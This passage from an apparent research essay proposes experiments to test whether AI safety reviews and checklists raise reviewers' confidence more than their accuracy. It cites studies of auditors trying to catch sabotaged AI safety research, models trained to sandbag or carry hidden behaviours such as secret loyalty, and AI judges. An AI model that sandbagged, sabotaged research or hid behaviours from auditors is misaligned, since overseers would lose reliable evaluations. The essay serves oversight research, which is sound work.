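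None of these papers tested whether reviewers of safety cases reach accurate verdicts, for example by planting flaws for them to find. The DeepMind reviewers found gaps in an argument, but nobody knows whether its conclusion was false.

Graydon and Holloway describe an experiment in which 31 master's students judged short arguments. The reported "accuracy" was how well the students' answers agreed with a formula that the researchers had fitted to those same answers, so it did not show whether the answers were correct. In a survey about another technique, 21 safety experts watched a presentation about it, and 13 then agreed that it would make assessments more accurate.

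## How could the effect be detected?

To find out whether a safety procedure raises confidence more than accuracy, researchers have to measure both, and compare people who used the procedure with people who didn't. Asking experts whether the procedure makes assessments more accurate only measures their opinion of it. Four designs could make the comparison for AI safety, and researchers tried parts of them in 2025 and 2026, mostly while studying something else.

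| Design | Measure | Source of the right answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Change in overconfidence | Cases with known answers | Few important cases have undisputed answers |
| Planted flaws | Hits and false alarms | The researchers' own record of what they planted | Planted flaws may not resemble real ones |
| Recorded forecasts | Brier score before and after a review | Later tests, outside reviews and incidents | Few events resolve soon, and a review can change them |
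| Reader survey | Confidence with and without the formal document | The same facts for every reader | Survey participants may not react as regulators would |

### A randomised trial

In a randomised trial, reviewers would judge cases such as test reports on models whose behaviour the researchers already know. Half the reviewers, chosen at random, would use a checklist. Each reviewer would decide whether a model is safe enough for a stated use and give the probability, from 50% to 100%, that this verdict is right. The researchers would then compare the two groups' overconfidence, which is their average confidence minus the share of their verdicts that were right.

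The number of verdicts needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*²

Here *δ* is the change the researchers want to detect, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the gap between confidence and correctness for a single verdict. The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. The gap varies a lot because each verdict is either right or wrong. If reviewers are always 85% sure and are right 68% of the time, the gap is either −0.15 or +0.85, with a standard deviation of about 0.47.

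The invented software reviewer's overconfidence rose by 12 points. To detect a change of that size, a trial needs about 240 verdicts in each group. Detecting a 6-point change would take about 960 in each group. Even the larger trial could not detect a 3-point rise in accuracy, but it could show that confidence had risen more than accuracy.

These figures assume that the verdicts are independent, but verdicts by the same person usually aren't. If each reviewer judges ten cases and her verdicts have a correlation of 0.1, the trial needs 1.9 times as many verdicts, or about 460 from 46 reviewers in each group. With a correlation of 0.3, it needs about 890 verdicts from 89 reviewers in each group. Judging the same case repeatedly may add nothing. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026), an AI auditor examined each of 24 flawed medical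 models three times. The three runs always agreed, so the 72 runs provided only as much information as 24.

*Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (2026) used a design that can reduce the number of participants a trial needs. Eight researchers each carried out four software reviews, two of them with an automatically generated report that followed a rubric. Every case was reviewed both with and without the report, by different people, so a difficult case could not favour either condition. Confidence averaged 4.06 out of 5 with the report and 3.63 without it. The paper presents this difference only as a description because there were just 32 reviews. A trial of overconfidence would need reviewers to state their confidence as probabilities instead of on a five-point scale, so that any rise in confidence could be compared with the rise in accuracy.

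### A placebo form

If the checklist group becomes more confident, the cause could be the checklist's questions or just the effort of filling it in. To separate the two, a third group could fill in a placebo form of the same length whose questions have no bearing on safety. For example, these reviewers might copy out the report's title, count its tables and note the length of each section.

Suppose mean confidence is 70% with no form, 78% with the placebo and 85% with the checklist. Filling in a form would then account for 8 points of the 15-point rise, and the checklist's content for the other 7. The Brazilian medical students who did a word puzzle were a good control for time spent, but a puzzle does not feel like reviewing a case, so it can't show whether the act of reviewing makes people more confident regardless of what the review contains.

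Researchers have used sham aids in studies of AI. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) compared a sham adaptive system with no adaptive system. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), people worked faster and performed better with a fake AI system, even when the researchers had told them to expect poor performance. A safety trial should therefore measure accuracy in the placebo group too, because a useless form might still make people try harder.

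AI models now do some reviewing, and they are much cheaper to test than people. *C2* (2026) describes two AI judges that chose between two answers, with or without a rubric. Rubrics picked at random from those the models had written rarely changed the judges' confidence and barely changed their accuracy, which went from 50.3% to 48.3% for one judge and from 61.0% to 62.4% for the other. The best rubrics raised accuracy by 8 and 14 points, while the worst lowered it by about 11 or 12. These figures probably exaggerate the difference between good and bad rubrics, because another model had graded the rubrics partly on how well they separated the right answer from the wrong one. But the results for random rubrics are evidence that having a rubric does not by itself make an AI judge more confident.

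### When experts dispute the answers

When researchers cannot check a judgement against facts, they often treat expert opinion as the right answer, but experts disagree. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had ten AI safety researchers score research proposals. They kept 92 pairs in which one researcher clearly and confidently preferred one proposal to the other. They estimate that other researchers would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. A more common measure gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs.

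An unreliable answer key would distort a trial's measure of overconfidence. Suppose two experts are equally reliable, make their mistakes independently, and agree 77% of the time. Each is then right about 87% of the time. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time would match one expert's answers only 72% of the time. If she were 80% confident, she would be well calibrated but would appear 8 points overconfident in the trial.

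Comparing two groups does not fully remove this error. If a checklist raised both confidence and accuracy by 10 points, accuracy measured against the expert's answers would rise by only about 7. The trial would then show a false rise in overconfidence of about 3 points. Disputed answers therefore bias a trial towards confirming the hypothesis, and researchers should avoid them where they can or correct for them.

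Baig and colleagues also tested a structured procedure on their experts, who scored proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. After the discussion, agreement with other researchers rose from 59% to 68% among judgements made with strong confidence, but fell from 53% to 49% among all judgements. Strong-confidence judgements made up about a fifth of the comparisons both before and after, so the discussion apparently did not make people more confident. It may have made their confidence a better guide to which judgements others would share.

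This counts mildly against the hypothesis, but the strong-confidence figures rest on only 76 comparisons before the discussion and 65 after it, and they measure agreement rather than accuracy. About a fifth of the disagreements arose because researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and there may be no right way to weigh them. The researchers also had only about ten minutes for each proposal, including the discussion.

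### Planted flaws

Researchers can avoid disputes over which safety cases or evaluation reports are flawed by creating the flaws themselves. They could take sound ones, alter half of them so that the evidence no longer supports the conclusion, and ask reviewers which to reject. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) would be a good source of realistic flaws, since it sorts doubts about published safety arguments into seven broad categories.

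Signal detection theory offers a way to analyse the results. A hit is a flawed report that the reviewer rejects, and a false alarm is a sound report that she rejects. Her ability to tell the two apart, written *d*′, is

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A reviewer who rejects flawed and sound reports equally often has a *d*′ of zero, so her approval is no evidence that a report is sound.

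The table shows three invented groups of reviewers.

| | Hits | False alarms | *d*′ | Share right if half the reports are flawed | Share right if a tenth are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 70% | 30% | 1.0 | 70% | 70% |
| Checklist that makes reviewers readier to approve | 50% | 15% | 1.0 | 68% | 82% |
| Checklist that helps reviewers find flaws | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 80% | 80% |

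Reviewers using the checklist that makes them more willing to approve miss 50% of flawed reports instead of 30%, and are no better at telling flawed reports from sound ones. Yet when only 10% of reports are flawed, this checklist produces the highest share of correct verdicts, because most reports deserve approval. An approved report would then have about a 6% chance of being flawed, compared with 5% without a checklist and 3% with the checklist that helps reviewers tell flawed reports from sound ones.

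A shift in the other direction can be just as misleading. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had AI judges grade security reports, some with planted flaws. A checklist written by an AI model led the judges to reject 99% of the flawed reports, but also 94% of the correct ones. They would be right 89% of the time if nine in ten reports were flawed, and 52% of the time if half were.

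The same researchers asked an AI judge whether human-labelled answers stuck to their sources. Without a checklist, it rejected 88% of the bad answers and 19% of the good ones. With ten general checks, it rejected 95% of the bad answers and 59% of the good ones, so *d*′ fell from about 2.0 to 1.4. An answer had to pass every check, so small errors add up. If ten checks each independently fail 5% of good answers, only about 60% of good answers will pass them all.

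### Auditors and sabotaged research

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) is close to the study needed to test the hypothesis. One researcher carried out ten AI safety projects honestly and then produced 12 versions with deliberate flaws meant to change the main conclusion. Twenty-five auditors made 104 audits, knowing that each project had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. They had 90 minutes for each audit, full records of the work and help from AI models.

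The auditors did little better than chance. If any probability above 54% counts as an accusation, they caught 51% of the sabotaged projects and accused 31% of the honest ones. Lowering the threshold to 30% raised these figures to 82% and 73%. The auditors were more suspicious of a sabotaged project than an honest one about 59% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The 95% interval is wide, from 37% to 77%, because the 104 audits covered only ten research questions and 25 people.

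The auditors' probabilities were also too extreme. Their average Brier score was 0.283 after 30 minutes and 0.264 after 90, both worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Moving every estimate halfway towards 50% would have improved their final score. Telling them the right answer after each audit brought no clear improvement, though most of them did too few audits for a fair test.

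All the auditors followed the same schedule, so the experiment does not show whether a procedure made them overconfident. Researchers could repeat it and give half the auditors a checklist. But with 52 audits in each group, they could reliably detect only a change of at least about 26 points, even if every audit were independent. Detecting a 12-point change would take 480 audits and 720 hours of auditors' time, and somebody would have to prepare many more research projects.

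Auditors also need a reason to state their real beliefs. In Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team trained two of five models to hide their abilities, and another team had to identify them. After up to 160 hours, the auditing team gave one of the two trained models a 25% probability of hiding its abilities and gave each of the three honest models more than 90%. By a rough calculation, the team's Brier score was 0.63. After up to 80 more hours, in which it could also retrain the models, its score improved to 0.45.

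Those scores suggest extreme overconfidence, but the rules of the game may have caused some of it. To win, the team had to assign a probability of guilt of at least 90% to each guilty model and no more than 50% to each honest one. Taylor and colleagues think this probably led the team to exaggerate its confidence. A trial could avoid this problem by rewarding people according to their Brier scores, because exaggerating would worsen their expected scores.

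### Counting false alarms

Some recent tests with planted flaws have counted only correct detections. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models, each with a hidden behaviour such as secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator could make up to ten guesses about each model. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of audits when the investigator could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. Because every model had a hidden behaviour, the test could not measure how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

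That rate can be very high. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports a test in which an AI auditor examined an ordinary model with no hidden behaviour planted in it. The auditor correctly concluded that there was none only 8% of the time with one way of questioning the model, and about half the time with two others.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71 of them, but it also made 512 comments, and nobody checked how many of the other comments were right. Liu and Yang's AI auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. They also checked the problems it reported, where a program could do so, and 60% failed the test they had set in advance. Most of those were real but small irregularities, which a safety reviewer would still have had to spend time on.

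Researchers should plant omissions as well as errors. All the AI reviewers in Litvak's study missed the same seven errors, all of which were deletions of information from the paper. A checklist could plausibly help most with such gaps. In *An Efficient Approach for Reviewing Security-Related Aspects in Agile Requirements Specifications* (2020), inspectors using one structured method found 92% of planted omissions in software requirements, while those using another found 32%. Across all defect types, the figures were 60% and 40%. The choice of checklist may therefore matter as much as whether people use one.

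Researchers also have to confirm that a planted flaw is present. According to *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), only seven of 13 AuditBench models showed their supposed behaviour clearly enough to meet criteria set in advance. If the behaviour is missing, an auditor who correctly finds nothing will seem to have failed.

It is harder to know whether planted flaws resemble the ones real authors leave in by accident. Reviewers also behave differently when they know that half the documents are flawed. A company could reduce this problem by telling staff that its normal review queue will occasionally contain altered reports, without saying which ones. It would remove those reports before anyone acted on them. It could use confidential reports for this and publish only the hit and false-alarm rates.

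The same method could test whether a good template hides bad reasoning. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that people may focus on presentation instead of the argument because safety cases are hard to review. Researchers could put the same flaw in a polished safety case and a plain one, then compare how often reviewers approve each version and how sure they are.

### Forecasts before and after a review

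A company that is willing to wait for answers can use real events instead of invented cases. Before and after a review meeting, each participant could write down the probability of several events whose outcomes will soon be known, such as an outside tester getting past a particular safeguard within three months. Anthropic's staff, for example, could have recorded in August the probability that METR would find it plausible that AI had already doubled the company's rate of progress. METR's review would have settled the question in November.

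Suppose an engineer gives each of ten safeguards a 20% chance of failing a later test, and lowers this to 5% after the review. If three fail, her Brier score worsens from 0.22 to about 0.27. If only one fails, it improves from 0.10 to about 0.09. The two forecasts score equally well at a failure rate of 12.5%, halfway between them.

Ten safeguards are far too few to judge the review by. If the true failure rate were 20%, it would take about 220 independent events to show, by the usual statistical standards, that her earlier forecasts were better. Large developers run many tests, so they could reach that number by combining forecasts from many reviews, though failures with a shared cause would add less evidence than independent ones.

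People can also forecast research results. Before six of the experiments in the sabotage study, Shenoy and colleagues asked three or four researchers to predict the main findings. Weighted by importance, 40% of the predictions were right, 28% partly right and 33% wrong. A company could ask its staff to attach probabilities to such predictions before and after discussing an experiment, then check whether the discussion had raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

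This design has two problems that waiting for more events will not solve. First, the review may change what the engineer is forecasting. If the meeting finds a weak safeguard and somebody fixes it, she is right to lower her forecast, so the forecasts should concern the version that the company eventually releases. Second, without a comparison group, the company can't tell whether the meeting changed people's minds or they would have changed them anyway after reading the test results. It could ask some colleagues, chosen at random, to read the same results without attending.

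Nobody can score forecasts of catastrophe in this way. If one analyst puts the yearly chance at one in 1,000 and another at one in a million, and no catastrophe happens, their Brier scores for that year will differ by only about a millionth. Companies can score forecasts of smaller failures, but someone who predicts those well may still be badly wrong about rare disasters. Companies could also test the prediction that staff judge risks better when they get prompt feedback, by comparing forecasts about safeguards that attackers test every day with forecasts about problems that take longer to appear.

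Confidentiality should be less of an obstacle than it seems. An outside assessor working inside the company could keep the forecasts, decide how each question resolved and publish the scores without describing the models or safeguards. The assessor should also choose some of the questions, because staff could otherwise pick only easy ones. Staff may be more careful than usual when they know their forecasts will be scored, so good scores would not prove that they are well calibrated the rest of the time.

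### The same facts in two formats

A safety document might also reassure people outside the company that developed the model. A survey experiment could test this by giving readers the same facts about an AI model, either in a plain summary or in a formal safety case, and asking them to estimate the probability that the model is safe enough for a stated use. The plain summary should also mention that the company has a safety framework. Otherwise, readers of the formal version would have an extra fact that might reasonably make them more confident.

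The experiment would be more informative if some readers saw strong evidence and others saw weak evidence. The table gives invented averages for readers' confidence that the model is safe enough.

| | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | 70% | 50% |
| Formal document that only reassures | 80% | 60% |
| Formal document that helps readers judge | 78% | 38% |

A formal document that only reassures readers raises their confidence by 10 points, whether the evidence is strong or weak. A document that helps readers judge the evidence raises their confidence when it is strong and lowers it when it is weak. Without a group of readers who see weak evidence, the two documents would appear to have almost the same effect.

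If readers' answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers would need about 390 readers in each group to detect a 5-point difference between two formats. To detect a 5-point change in the gap between answers for strong and weak evidence, they would need about 785 in each of four groups, or 3,140 in all. Online surveys can easily reach that size. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) describes a randomised experiment with more than 7,000 observations in each of several conditions. The experiment also compared identical versions labelled as different and found no difference in trust, which is a useful check that the random assignment worked.

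The survey could not recruit thousands of regulators, insurers or legislators, the readers who matter most. The format might affect a regulator less than a member of the public, because she may read a document for a week and know which questions to ask, while a member of the public may spend five minutes on it and have nothing at stake. A smaller survey of specialists would be worth running even if it could detect only large differences.

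### Results that would count against the hypothesis

Finding no significant rise in overconfidence would not be enough to reject the hypothesis. With 240 independent verdicts in each group, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way, so an estimate of zero would be compatible with an 8-point rise. A trial with an estimate of zero would need about 1,900 verdicts per group to rule out a rise of more than 3 points.

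Several trials of that quality would be strong evidence against the hypothesis if they tested procedures that AI developers use and found that accuracy rose at least as much as confidence. Studies with planted flaws would count against it if reviewers became better at telling flawed reports from sound ones without becoming more overconfident in their verdicts. Recorded forecasts would also count against it if reviews improved people's Brier scores without increasing their overconfidence.

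Among outside readers, the strongest result against the hypothesis would be that a formal document lowers their confidence when the evidence is weak. If formal documents reassured readers but reviewers who followed the procedures were still well calibrated, the hypothesis would hold only for readers.

Researchers should choose these tests and thresholds before they see results. Liu and Yang fixed their judging rules and their list of planted flaws before the first audit, and reported later changes separately. A developer testing its own safety framework has more at stake in the answer than Liu and Yang did, so it should file its plan with someone outside the company.
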